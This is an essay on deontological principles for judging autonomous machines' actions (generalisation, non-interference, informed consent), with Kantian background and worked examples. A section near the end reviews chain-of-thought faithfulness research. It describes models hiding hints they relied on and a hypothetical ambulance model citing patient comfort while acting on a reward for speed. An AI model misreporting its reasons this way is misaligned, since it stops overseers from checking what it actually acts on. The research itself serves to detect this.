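# Non-interference, informed consent and generalisation as principles for justifying what autonomous machines do

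## The three principles and the agents they were written for

Generalisation, non-interference and informed consent are three principles for judging whether an autonomous machine may carry out a given action. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University began publishing them in 2018, and Thomas Donaldson of the Wharton School soon joined them. They start from deontology, the family of moral theories that judge actions by duties or rules and not only by results. In most of their papers they write the principles in modal logic, which has symbols for what must be so and what may be so. A programmer can then check a machine's instructions against each principle.

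Suppose a robot in a nursing home offers a patient her medicine at the prescribed hour and she refuses it. The robot has a rule to report refusals to the nursing staff, but she doesn't want it to, because she thinks she should decide what goes into her body. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) then makes the case harder by adding that the patient becomes disoriented without the medicine, and that the staff confine disoriented patients to the building because the streets outside are busy. She may have planned to go out anyway, and may have had a coherent reason for taking the risk. The question is whether the robot may report her refusal.

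Under the principle of generalisation, an agent must be able rationally to believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted on them. The robot's reporting meets this requirement. The robot reports refusals so that the nurses will know about them, and the nurses would still learn of refusals if every such robot reported every one.

Non-interference is more troublesome. An agent may not adopt a plan that it is rationally constrained to believe interferes with another agent's ethical plan, meaning that it would be irrational to deny the interference. This rule does not protect the patient's wish for secrecy, because a wish is not a plan of action. Her outing is a plan, though, and the report would end it, so the rule fails as it stands.

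Under the principle of informed consent, interference is not a violation if the person affected knowingly and freely accepted that it might happen, and if accepting it was itself a coherent plan. If the patient agreed to the reporting policy when she moved in, the designer can restrict the rule to patients who agreed, and the restricted rule could pass.

Hooker and Kim call non-interference the principle of respecting autonomy. They add an interference principle, under which coercion that prevents only unethical behaviour does not violate autonomy, so a robot may grab the arm of someone stealing a phone. Only the 2019 article lists consent as a separate principle. In the 2018 and 2021 papers, consent is a qualification within the autonomy principle, and the third principle is a utilitarian one about producing the most good.

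### Deontology and its Kantian roots

Deontology takes its name from the Greek word for duty. It is usually contrasted with consequentialism, the view that a choice is right when it brings about the best state of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the disagreement with a surgeon who has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If killing the healthy patient would have no other relevant consequences, a consequentialist must hold that the surgeon is permitted, and even required, to do it. Traditional deontologists hold that some choices are forbidden however good their results.

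Under Hooker and Kim's utilitarian principle, an agent considers only actions that have passed the other two tests, and picks the one that it can rationally believe will do the most good. The surgeon's operation would be ruled out before this comparison, since killing a patient interferes with nearly everything the patient had planned.

Two of the tests derive from Immanuel Kant's ethics. Kant called the basic moral rule the categorical imperative, because it binds people whatever they want, and gave it several formulations. The Formula of Universal Law allows one to act only on a maxim (roughly, a personal policy) that one can at the same time will as a law for everyone. Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, explains it with Kant's example of the lying promise. If everyone made promises without meaning to keep them, people would stop trusting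 promises, and making one would be pointless. The Formula of Humanity requires one to treat humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, "never simply as a means, but always at the same time as an end". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics*, this requires at least that anyone affected by an action could rationally consent to it.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, trace generalisation to Kant's first formula and respect for autonomy to his second, and add that their own formulations differ from his. The difference is substantial, since Kant's first formula depends on what a person can will, while the modern test depends on what an agent can rationally believe would happen if everybody acted alike. That is partly a question of fact, which a survey might help to answer.

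The principles depart further from Kant's second formula, which concerns the worth of persons. The non-interference test checks whether two plans can both go ahead. Consent also plays a different role. The encyclopedia reads Kant as requiring that the affected person could rationally agree, whereas in the nursing home she must actually have agreed.

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, thinks the proposal has lost something important, because a deontological ethics for machines should put more weight on never treating a person as a mere means. In McDonald's view, telling a means from a mere means and recognising what makes someone a person both take ethical insight, which checking plans for consistency does not provide.

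Hooker and Kim answer, in part, that deontology need not follow Kant's historical theory. They base their whole account on the universality of reason, the premise that if I take certain reasons to justify my action, I must take them to justify the same action for anyone to whom they apply. Generalisation follows almost immediately. The argument for non-interference is roughly that if I override your plans for some set of reasons, you could conceivably have the same reasons to override mine. I am therefore endorsing interference with my own plans, and in effect deciding not to do what I decide to do.

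That relies heavily on universality. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are signs that Kant did not regard his derivation of the Formula of Universal Law as self-sufficient until he had introduced the idea of humanity as an end. If so, Hooker and Kim rely on universality more than Kant did, and McDonald criticises the right part of their argument.

### How the proposal developed

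The first paper grew out of a disagreement about the medicine robot. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, pioneers of machine ethics, had built a system that learned from ethicists' verdicts how to weigh duties against one another. In their 2018 conference paper, *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim objected to basing the system on those verdicts. They argued that experts' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's, and that where experts disagree, the system has nothing to learn from. The Andersons advised keeping machines from choosing at all in such cases, but Hooker and Kim replied that not choosing is itself a choice.

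Their evidence about experts did not fully support their claim. The survey they cited compared ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and, as they admit in a footnote, did not directly test the ethicists' intuitions. By 2021 they were citing studies of professional philosophers' judgements, which turned out to be as vulnerable to irrelevant factors as lay people's.

The other objection concerned autonomy. In the Andersons' original case, the patient loses only a little comfort by skipping the medicine, and the Andersons assumed that telling the supervisor would violate her autonomy. Hooker and Kim found no justification for this beyond expert opinion. The patient would rather nobody knew, but the report does not stop her from doing anything she planned to do. Whether reporting her refusal violates her autonomy therefore depends on whether autonomy covers a person's preferences or only her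 plans.

When Donaldson joined them, Kim and Hooker widened their focus to value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) distinguishes systems that imitate what people do or say they value from systems anchored to a moral principle. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was of the first kind. It learned conversation from Twitter users, some of whom sent it racist and misogynistic remarks, and it made similar remarks until Microsoft shut it down.

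Their other example is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. This worked because the pedestrians were well behaved. The authors suggest that training it on a crowded New York street might have produced a "demon wheelchair". In both cases the machine learns what people do, which doesn't establish what anyone ought to do. Philosophers call inferring one from the other the naturalistic fallacy, or the is-ought gap. Filtering bad examples out of the training data doesn't close the gap, since whoever filters them needs a principle for telling good from bad.

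The 2021 paper gives the fullest version of their answer. Applying an ethical principle to a particular plan yields a test proposition, which is a factual statement that must be true if the plan is to satisfy the principle. Observation, perhaps with the help of machine learning, then settles whether the statement is true. Facts about people's behaviour and opinions are used as evidence for the test proposition and never as the source of the principle, which keeps the "is" separate from the "ought". But the method can justify a plan only if the principles are right, and in this paper Kim and colleagues expressly decline to defend them, referring the reader to the philosophical literature instead.

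Hooker restated the generalisation principle in the same form as before in a short position paper, *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, in Nerode and Liu's workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024). The paper leaves respect for autonomy to be treated in a similar way.

### Two senses of "autonomous"

The 2019 article differs a little from the others because it addresses the fear that machines will become a law unto themselves and turn against us as they grow more autonomous. Hooker and Kim think much of this fear comes from conflating two ideas.

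In engineering and law, "autonomous" usually means independent of human control. One definition describes an agent that senses its environment and acts on it "in pursuit of its own agenda". California's law on testing self-driving cars counts a vehicle as autonomous if it can drive without a human operator's active physical control or monitoring. A machine can be autonomous in this sense however it behaves. For example, a caregiver robot that has to work out for itself how to achieve a goal could put the owner's cat in the microwave to make dinner.

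Philosophers in Kant's tradition, by contrast, call an agent autonomous when it acts on reasons of its own. Hooker and Kim develop this idea by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. All behaviour has a causal explanation, such as biology or circuitry. Some behaviour can also be explained by the agent's reasons for it, and only that behaviour is action. A mosquito bites because of its chemistry, and it is unreasonable to suppose that it deliberated first. A hiccup also has only a causal explanation, but if I hold my breath to stop the hiccups, I do so for a reason as well, because I have heard that it sometimes works and think it worth trying. My reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain what I did.

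A self-driving car can therefore be fully autonomous by California's definition and not autonomous by this one. If a neural network's output makes the car brake, the output causes the braking but is not a reason for it. A person can also be autonomous in one sense but not the other. A student who insists that 2 + 2 = 5, and calls this an autonomous choice, is independent of the teacher but has misunderstood autonomy.

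Ethics comes in through the requirement that reasons be consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* (2004), Kant held that immorality violates a standard of rationality and is therefore irrational. Hooker and Kim go further. They claim that unethical behaviour is not really action, and conclude that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical.

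### Whose plan is on trial

The machines in the 2018 paper run on internal rules without constant supervision, but none is autonomous in the second sense. Hooker and Kim write, "The human programmer is the agent", and ask which rules a human can ethically put into a machine. The 2021 paper takes the same view. In its examples of self-driving vehicles, the agent whose beliefs and reasons count is the software designer.

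Hooker and Kim (2019) apply the tests to the designer for now, then describe a later machine that would form its own plans. It would have to give reasons for its actions and work out whether those reasons survive generalisation. An ambulance of this kind would have to check whether other drivers would still make way if every ambulance abused its siren. The machine would need the formal properties of an agent, but not feelings or sympathy. Hooker and Kim call building one extremely daunting and possibly feasible only in limited domains such as driving or household chores, and they take no position on whether anyone should try.

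The verdict can depend on which agent is judged. If it is the designer of the nursing-home robot, the question is what someone writing a general rule could rationally believe about patients as a group. Hooker and Kim say that a policy of reporting without consent is unethical if any patient has a plan that it would block. The robot itself would be judged by what it can rationally believe about this patient tonight, when it may have heard her say that she is going out, or may have good grounds for thinking that she is not.

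The wording has since become looser. In the 2024 position paper, Hooker gives "a self-driving car" as an example of the agent that a rule applies to, but a separate system evaluates the rules offline, so the car still does not do the moral reasoning.

Ulgen argues that the duty to apply Kant's imperative should stay permanently with the humans who design, develop, test and deploy machines, because machines lack the rational capacity and free will it presupposes. This fits the designer version well but contradicts the 2019 one, and the disagreement is over whether the formal structure of acting on reasons is enough for agency. McDonald makes the more practical objection that judging what it is rational to believe, and what others take as justifying their actions, is very demanding for a machine. This objection applies to the 2019 machine but is weaker against the 2018 paper, where the programmer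 does the judging.

### Necessary conditions

Kim and colleagues (2021) present each principle as a necessary condition for ethical conduct and do not claim that the list is exhaustive. A necessary condition has to hold, but it may not be sufficient, meaning enough to settle the matter. A passenger needs a valid ticket to board a flight, for example, but also has to reach the gate in time. In an earlier version of the paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) write that the conditions "may not be jointly sufficient". The 2024 formula also states a necessary condition, since under it a rule is ethical *only if* it passes.

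This is easy to reverse by accident, as in McDonald's paraphrase, where an action is permitted *if* it passes a test, which makes each test sufficient by itself. In the case of the medicine robot, Hooker and Kim saw no clear reason in 2018 to think that either reporting or keeping quiet fails to generalise. On McDonald's reading, that would permit the robot to report anyone, including the patient whose outing the report ruins and who never agreed to the policy. On Hooker and Kim's reading, the non-interference test still counts against reporting her.

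So in this scheme, an action is permitted when no test has ruled it out. The permission is provisional, because someone may later establish another necessary condition that the action fails. Passing only one test does even less to show that an action is permissible. Hooker and Kim, for example, remark that stopping a person from stealing a bicycle does not violate that person's autonomy, but that the coercion may be unethical for other reasons.

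Unlike the other two principles, informed consent applies only to plans that would otherwise interfere with someone's ethical plans, so a robot that interferes with no such plans needs no one's consent. Consent removes only the objection of interference. If a rule's reasons would no longer hold if everyone acted on them, the rule still fails the generalisation principle, even when a patient has consented by signing the admission form.

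## Stating an action together with its reasons

Judging an action by any of the three principles requires knowing the reasons for it as well as the behaviour. Suppose an ambulance passes with its siren on. Applying the generalisation principle means checking whether the driver's reasons for using the siren would still hold if everyone acted on them, which is impossible without knowing those reasons. Hooker's position paper in Nerode and Liu's volume calls what the principle assesses "an action-cum-rationale".

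Non-interference also depends on the other person's reasons. If I meant to cross the road only when no car was coming, a robot that pulls me out of a car's path has not interfered with my plan. Consent works by changing the plan. Hooker and Kim imagine a patient who plans to travel next month but signs a release for surgery by a robot, knowing that complications could follow. The patient now plans to travel if there are no complications, so complications do not thwart the plan.

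### Action plans

The standard example is a theft. I see watches on open display in a shop and steal one, because I would like to have it and can get away with taking it. Kim and colleagues break this into three statements about an agent *a*:

- C₁(a): *a* would like to possess an item on display in a shop.
- C₂(a): *a* can get away with stealing the item.
- A(a): *a* will steal the item.

With ∧ for "and", the action plan is:

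C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ⇒ A(a)

In the general form, C(a) ⇒ A(a), C stands for all the reasons together, and the double arrow means that the agent *a* takes them to justify the action A. The arrow does not mean that C logically entails A, since someone could want the watch, be able to get away with stealing it, and leave it where it is without contradiction. It doesn't describe a cause either, since a reason here is a consideration that the agent consciously takes to justify the choice.

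An action plan is close to what Kant called a maxim. In a 2018 draft of the article on truly autonomous machines, Hooker explains that the name was changed because "maxim" is unidiomatic in English and tends to bring in irrelevant Kantian ideas. The conditional form also suits programmers, who already write if-then rules.

The tests ask what an agent could reasonably believe about a plan, and for this Hooker and Kim borrow two symbols from modal logic and add a third:

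- □S means that the agent is rationally constrained to believe S, so that denying S would be irrational. If I am standing in a downpour, □(it is raining).
- ◇S means that the agent can rationally believe S. If I have seen no forecast, ◇(it will rain tomorrow), and equally ◇(it will stay dry tomorrow).
- P(S) means that S is physically possible. If the station is a mile away, P(I walk there in half an hour) is true and P(I walk there in ten seconds) is false.

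◇S is equivalent to ¬□¬S, where ¬ means "not", so the agent can rationally believe S unless it is rationally required to deny S. This is a weak standard, as the weather example shows, and it largely determines how the tests treat risk. ◇P(S) means that the agent can rationally believe that S is possible, and the generalisation test takes this form.

Here □ marks what an agent would be irrational to deny, whereas in logics of knowledge and belief it usually marks what the agent does know or believe. Kim and colleagues say they use the notation only to state the principles more exactly, and that they define no deductive system or formal semantics. The notation therefore shows where a test depends on a judgement about rational belief, but provides no method for making that judgement.

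### Three requirements on the reasons

For Hooker and Kim, an if-then sentence that fits an agent's behaviour is an action plan only if its reasons are jointly sufficient, meaning that the agent has decided to act whenever all of them hold. If I would leave the watch alone because a shop assistant might lose their job over it, then "nobody will be fired" is one of my reasons, and a list without it is incomplete.

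Each reason must also be individually necessary, meaning that without it the agent will not necessarily act. If I would take the watch even when certain to be caught, being able to get away with it is not one of my reasons.

Finally, the plan must be as general as it can be while still describing the agent's reasoning correctly. Hooker and Kim call such a plan maximal, and state the requirement formally:

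Suppose C ⇒ A is an action plan, where C states the reasons for action A. If C′ implies C but C does not imply C′, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan.

The single arrow is ordinary implication. C′ implies C, but C does not imply C′, so C′ is the narrower set of reasons. Suppose I would steal anything on display that I wanted and could get away with taking. Wanting a watch on display implies wanting an item on display, but not the reverse, so the sentence about watches only applies my plan to a particular case. Hooker and Kim's first version was about wanting a new watch. Kim and colleagues changed this to wanting an item in a shop in their 2019 preprint, because its being a watch was irrelevant to the justification.

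The formula rules out a narrow plan once somebody knows the general one, but it gives no method for finding the general one.

### The ambulance and its siren

In the 2018 version of the example, an ambulance driver uses the siren although there is no medical emergency. The driver's reasons seem to be: I am late for an appointment with my boss, the traffic will make me late unless I use the siren, and I can get away with it. This list meets the first two requirements because the driver would use the siren whenever all three conditions held, and would not necessarily use it without the appointment.

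Hooker and Kim then ask what the driver would do if trouble starting the engine made them late to collect children from day care. A driver with no reason to treat the two cases differently would use the siren again. The driver's real reasons are therefore more general: it is really important to be on time, I will be late without the siren, and I can get away with it.

The general plan of using the siren whenever it is important to be on time fails the generalisation principle. If every ambulance driver did this, the city would crack down and monitor its drivers, and nobody would get away with misusing the siren. The rule about the boss would pass, because drivers are so rarely late for the boss in heavy traffic that the city would have little to react to.

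In the 2019 version, the problem lies in the software of a self-driving ambulance. The designer lets the ambulance use its siren in medical emergencies, which is acceptable, but adds further instructions. Under one of them, if a patient needs non-emergency transport from location X to location Y between 9 and 10 am and the siren would make the journey faster, the ambulance must use it and take route Z. The designer writes a separate instruction for each pair of locations and each time of day because the best route differs. A town with 20 pick-up points has 380 one-way journeys, so covering a full day hour by hour would take 9,120 instructions.

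Each instruction passes when tested separately. If every ambulance making that journey in that hour used its siren, other drivers would hardly notice and would still make way, so the siren would still save time. But together the instructions tell ambulances to use the siren on every non-emergency journey it would shorten. The designer's real reason is to move patients faster, so the plan to test is the general one of using the siren and taking the best route whenever a patient needs non-emergency transport and the siren would make it faster. That plan fails because, if all ambulances followed it, other drivers would ignore them and the siren would save no time.

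The formal statement needs a small change before it gives this result. It compares two sets of reasons for the same action, but here the actions also differ, since the narrow instruction specifies route Z and the general plan specifies the best route. A person sees at once that the choice of route is irrelevant, but a program that compared the rules literally would not match them until somebody had rewritten both actions as "use the siren".

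Hooker and Kim then let a neural network determine when to use the siren. The plan becomes to use the siren whenever a network with a particular architecture, training method and data set recommends it for a patient. To test this plan, the designer must find out what would happen if all ambulances followed the network's recommendations. The network might recommend the siren on a handful of non-emergency journeys or on most of them, and the designer may be unable to tell which by inspecting it.

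This fits their view that a network's output is only a cause of behaviour, provided that the plan belongs to the designer, who takes the network's recommendation as a reason to switch the siren on. But the generality requirement then applies to the designer again, a step that Hooker and Kim do not take. A designer who trained the network purely to shorten journeys relies on it for that reason. The architecture and the data set are not part of the reason, just as route Z was not, so the designer's plan is the one that has already failed. A designer who trained the network to copy conscientious ambulance crews has a different reason, and that plan might pass.

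### The problem of relevant descriptions

The ambulance example answers an objection that philosophers had raised against Kant's principle long before anyone proposed applying it to machines. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) complained that Kant never considered that a lie could be relevantly described as anything more specific than a lie, such as a lie told in particular circumstances. His rule about maxims, she wrote, "is useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". If I may describe my lie as one told to a left-handed tax inspector on a Tuesday, I can happily will that everyone should lie in that situation, since people would still trust one another. Anscombe likewise complained that the utilitarian John Stuart Mill had not noticed that acts of murder and theft could be described in other ways.

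O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, illustrates the difficulty with a case from Anscombe's book *Intention*. A man moves his arm up and down, which pumps water into a cistern, which poisons a water supply, which poisons the people in a villa, who are war criminals. All these descriptions of his action are true, but they differ in ethical significance.

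O'Neill doubts that this is a weakness specific to Kant. If it is a problem at all, it affects every ethical theory that judges acts under descriptions, including the Aristotelian kind that Anscombe thought could do without the modern notion of moral obligation. Only a radical particularism, which claims to judge each case without classifying it, would avoid the problem.

O'Neill is also dissatisfied with the usual solutions. The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman proposed "rules of moral salience", which people absorb in childhood and which alert them to features of a situation that call for moral justification. John McDowell relied on a trained capacity to read situations correctly. O'Neill asks how we know that these rules or capacities pick out the morally relevant descriptions. In addition, if Herman's rules settle so much, it is unclear how much is left for the categorical imperative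 to settle.

O'Neill then turns to Kant's distinction between determining and reflecting judgement. In determining judgement, I already have a concept and ask whether it applies, for example whether this bird is a chaffinch. In reflecting judgement, I have only the bird and try to work out what kind it is. Determining judgement cannot solve Anscombe's problem, because it takes the description as given. Reflecting judgement resembles what Herman and McDowell propose. Both kinds of judgement start from an existing case, and O'Neill points out that Kant was classifying theoretical judgements here, not practical ones.

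Her book *Acting on Principle*, which Hooker and Kim praise for its reconstruction of the generalisation argument, gives a more direct answer, which is that the relevant description is the one in the agent's own maxim. This is plausible for someone who is deciding what to do, because they have a plan that mentions only some features of their situation, rather than a finished act with countless true descriptions.

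Taken alone, that answer lets me choose a convenient maxim. The generality requirement removes much of this freedom, because the plan must be the most general one that is true of my reasoning. If I would also have lied to a right-handed inspector on a dry Wednesday, the weather and the inspector's left hand were not among my reasons. Hooker and Kim supply the stipulation Anscombe asked for by counting a feature as relevant if the agent takes it as part of the justification. This replaces a question about moral importance with a question of fact about how somebody reasons, and comparisons like the one with the day-care trip provide evidence for answering it. I think this defeats the objection about tailor-made descriptions, which is the form of the objection most dangerous to a designer who writes rules.

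Stating an action together with its reasons does not rule out every overly narrow rule. A driver might sincerely believe that appointments with the boss are unlike any other engagement, and use the siren only for them. The narrow rule is then the driver's real plan, and it passes the generalisation principle. An agent's reasons can also leave out what matters most. The man at the pump may know about the poison but think only about his wages, and "I pump water when I am paid to" passes the generalisation principle too. The non-interference principle is more useful here because it depends on what he is rationally constrained to believe his pumping will do to other people's plans, even if he leaves the poison out of his reasons.

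Somebody also has to establish what the agent's reasons are. Hooker and Kim concede in the 2018 paper that humans must identify the maximal plans before testing them, but say this requires human judgement only about matters of fact. When the agent is a designer, colleagues can ask what a rule is for and compare the answer with the other rules in the program, but a machine that produces its own justifications is harder to question.

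### What counts as a language model's reason

In the 2018 draft, Hooker suggests that engineers might train a neural network to "concoct reasons for its output" and then apply the ethical tests to those reasons. Language models can already produce such reasons, and many write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. If such a model controlled an ambulance, it could readily supply a reason for using the siren. But a concocted reason may have had nothing to do with the decision, in which case engineers would be testing a plan that the machine never acted on.

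Hooker's draft sets a fairly low standard for having reasons. In its example, a household robot neglects the dishes and, when its owner asks why, explains that its joints are rusting and its mechanic advised it to stay away from water. If the owner can routinely deal with the robot in this way, the owner can rationally regard it as an agent, even if it is not completely transparent. The 2019 article sets a stricter standard, under which the if-part of a plan must capture "the true reason for the action".

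Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. Faithfulness concerns causes, which Hooker and Kim distinguish from reasons, so faithful reasoning would not prove that a model has reasons in their sense. Unfaithful reasoning is still evidence that the model did not act on the stated plan, because it is hard to see how a model could act on a consideration that made no difference to what it did.

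In the most common experiment, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint that favours one answer, such as a remark attributing that answer to an authority. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that these models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time.

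Other results are more favourable. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models described such cues significantly better than ordinary models did, across several types of cue and after a correction for false positives. But *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research in which models appeared faithful yet remained hard to monitor because they omitted key factors from their reasoning. Model families differed sharply in this respect.

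Chen and colleagues report that reasoning models that had relied on a hint left it out of their reasoning more than 80% of the time. In Hooker and Kim's terms, the reasons given without the hint are not jointly sufficient. For example, an ambulance model might use the siren because its instructions mention that the dispatcher rewards fast journeys, and then write only about the patient's comfort. Anyone who tested the plan based on comfort would not be testing the plan the model acted on.

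A chain of thought can also contain reasons that the answer did not depend on. Lanham and colleagues (2023) looked for these by making models answer early and removing steps from their reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning and measures whether they affect what the model writes next. If a model reaches the same answer despite a serious error in its stated reasons, the answer probably did not depend on those reasons.

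*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that chains of thought are often "performative", meaning that the model keeps generating text long after it has settled on its answer. The paper also reports observations that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. If so, a model's reasoning about a difficult routing problem may deserve more trust than its explanation of a simple decision about the siren.

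*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a test much like the day-care question. An observer sees a model's answer to one question, with or without the model's explanation, and predicts its answer to a related question. A faithful explanation should make the prediction more accurate, and the study concludes that models' explanations do help. Suppose an ambulance model explains that it used the siren because the patient was in pain. An observer should then expect the siren for the next patient in similar pain, even on a different route and at a different hour, and if the siren stays off, pain was at most part of the reason the model used it the first time.

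Two other methods make the model's own account easier to refute. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has the model edit an input to reverse its own prediction, then checks whether the edit does so. The study also measures how small the edit is and how much it overlaps with the evidence human annotators marked. *Position* (2026) takes the factors described as decisive in a model's chain of thought, alters them in the prompt, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. The paper proposes using the same measure in training so that models learn to give more faithful reasoning.

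*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests that alter the input are poorly suited to self-explanations. Asking a model to explain itself can change the decision being explained. Models may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single changed answer proves little. The second problem can be solved by running each version of the case many times and comparing how often the siren comes on, though this is laborious. The first is harder to solve, because a model may decide differently when asked to explain itself than when left to drive.

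On Hooker and Kim's account, the best candidate for a model's real reason is the most general consideration that predicts its choices over many altered cases, whether or not that consideration appears in the model's output. There may be no such consideration. The designer would still have to justify the plan of using the siren whenever the model selects it, and would have to find out how often sirens would be used if every ambulance used the same model.

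## The generalisation test

Kim and colleagues write the generalisation principle as a formula. An action plan C(a) ⇒ A(a) passes only if

◇P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

The parts, from the inside out, are:

- ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)): every agent x has the same plan as a.
- C(a): a's own reasons apply.
- A(a): a carries out the action.
- P: it is physically possible for all of this to be true together.
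- ◇: a can rationally believe that it is possible.

So *a* must be able to believe rationally that everyone could have the plan while *a*'s reasons still applied and *a* still acted on them. The ∧ signs express Kant's phrase "at the same time" by placing *a*'s action in the same world as everyone else's.

Taken literally, this formula is very easy to satisfy. It is physically possible for a shopkeeper to leave watches in an open case even after a hundred thefts. The plan is also conditional, so everyone could have it while hardly anyone acted on it. If most shops locked up their watches, would-be thieves would wait for a careless shopkeeper, and just one would make the formula true.

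Kim and colleagues apply the test more strictly. They treat evidence that drivers *would* ignore sirens if every ambulance misused them as evidence that sirens *could not* still save time. In practice, they check whether an agent can rationally believe that the reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted on them, given how people normally respond. This check matches their wording of the principle, and their verdicts depend on it.

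### A theft and two lies

The watch thief wants an item on display, C₁(a), and can get away with stealing it, C₂(a). Many other customers want a watch and could steal one just as easily. If they all did, the shop would put the watches under glass and install a security system, and the thief could no longer get away with it. C₂(a) would then be false, and one false reason is enough for the plan to fail, even though the thief would still want the watch.

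How shops would react to widespread theft is a question of fact, and Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners what they would do. In their 2018 paper they suggested polling people on whether anyone could get away with stealing unguarded goods if everyone tried. They admitted that popular opinion can be irrational, but thought it might serve as a first approximation to rational belief.

Hooker and Kim also consider someone who lies just because it is convenient to deceive people. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe such lies, so the liar would no longer have that reason to lie. In their 2019 article they add that the argument claims only that the liar's reasons are inconsistent with everyone's acting on them. It doesn't predict that everyone will lie, and one person's lying won't make others start.

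Some lies pass the generalisation test. In the 1940s Anne Frank and her family hid from the Nazis in an Amsterdam office building, and their helpers told the police that they did not know where the family was. As Hooker explains in *Doing Ethics with Our Brains*, the helpers lied because it would help to conceal the family. If everyone with this reason lied, the police would probably believe none of them, but they would be no closer to finding anyone. The lie would still help to conceal the family, so the helpers' reason for lying would still hold. Kant himself, however, notoriously seemed to forbid lying even to a murderer whose intended victim is hiding in your house.

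However, the verdict depends on the exact reason for the action. Suppose a helper tells the police that the building is empty so that they will believe it and leave without searching. If everyone who was hiding someone said this, the police would search anyway. The lie therefore fails the test, even though it protects the same family from the same police. It passes if the helper's plan is instead to tell it whenever there is the slightest chance that it might help.

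### Deriving the test from the universality of reason

Hooker and Kim's argument for the principle has four steps:

1. When I act, I take certain reasons to justify my action.
2. Since reason is universal, I must take them to justify the same action for anyone to whom they apply.
3. In deciding to act for these reasons, I therefore decide that everyone who has them should act in the same way.
4. If my reasons would no longer hold once everyone did so, I have adopted a policy that defeats my own reasons for it, and my reasoning contradicts itself.

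In defence of step 2, Hooker says that perhaps nobody knows that reason is universal, but that all of science accepts it as a working hypothesis and ethics needs nothing more. Few critics would dispute that, but the argument is weak in what it infers from step 2.

Suppose I take a window seat on a train because it is free. I must agree that anyone who finds it free is justified in taking it, but I need not believe that it would still be free if everyone took it. My reason justifies people when it applies to them, and it would apply to nobody if the seat were occupied. In the same way, a thief can hold the nasty but consistent view that anyone who can get away with stealing is justified in doing so, and that nobody would be justified if the shops locked everything up.

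Hooker and Kim reply, in effect, that choosing is more than believing. They write, "Every choice of action for myself is a choice for all agents", and call this "legislating", a word borrowed from Kant. But someone can agree that other people would be justified without deciding anything on their behalf, and step 3 requires such a decision.

Korsgaard, a leading defender of Kant's test, claims less for it than Hooker and Kim do. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) writes that a contradiction in the universalised maxim "would not prove that there is a contradiction in your maxim". She thinks the test shows whether a reason is sufficient, and that a full defence depends on Kant's later argument about autonomy. She later tried to supply such a defence herself, but *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* argues that two of her main arguments cannot provide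 the foundation she wants. Hooker and Kim are trying to establish from consistency alone what other Kantians think requires much more. The test may still be good at detecting unfairness even if failing it doesn't make a person's reasoning incoherent.

### Three readings of the contradiction

Kant held that some maxims cannot even be thought of as universal laws without contradiction. Commentators disagree about what kind of contradiction he meant, and Korsgaard distinguishes three answers.

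On the logical reading, the action becomes inconceivable once everyone adopts the maxim. Kant's lying promise fits this reading well. If everyone made lying promises to get loans, lenders would stop accepting promises to repay, the practice would die out, and the borrower would be making a kind of promise that no longer existed.

Violence is harder for the test to rule out. Korsgaard imagines a mother who kills a baby that cries more than average at night, so that she can get enough sleep. Killing is not a practice that can die out from abuse, and a world in which every mother had this maxim is conceivable.

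On the teleological reading, a maxim fails the test if, as a universal law, it would conflict with a natural purpose. Kant argued that self-love exists to preserve life, so a law of nature under which self-love led people to suicide would contradict itself. Korsgaard objects that a person who no longer wants to live is not committed to that purpose, and could consistently will that both self-love and its purpose disappear.

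On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends, the action would stop achieving its purpose if everyone did it. The lying borrower wants cash, and in a world full of lying borrowers a false promise wouldn't produce any. Her main argument is that Kant already uses this kind of contradiction when he discusses means and ends. A rational person who wills an end also wills the necessary means within their power. The borrower relies on false promises as a means to cash while willing a world in which they wouldn't work. The lie is also unfair, because it works only while other people keep their promises.

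The practical reading also rules out some violence. Suppose the runner-up for a job considers murdering the successful candidate. If this were the standard way to get a job, the murderer would be the next victim and could not keep the job. But someone who kills only for revenge would still get it if everyone else did the same. Korsgaard admits that it is difficult to find a contradiction in that case.

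Hooker and Kim's formula comes closest to the practical reading. It contains nothing about natural purposes. It requires that A(a) remain possible, so a plan to make a promise would fail if promises no longer existed, as on the logical reading. But a plan usually fails because C(a) would be false. The reasons in C tend to include a belief that the action will work, such as "I can get away with it", and that belief is false once the action stops working.

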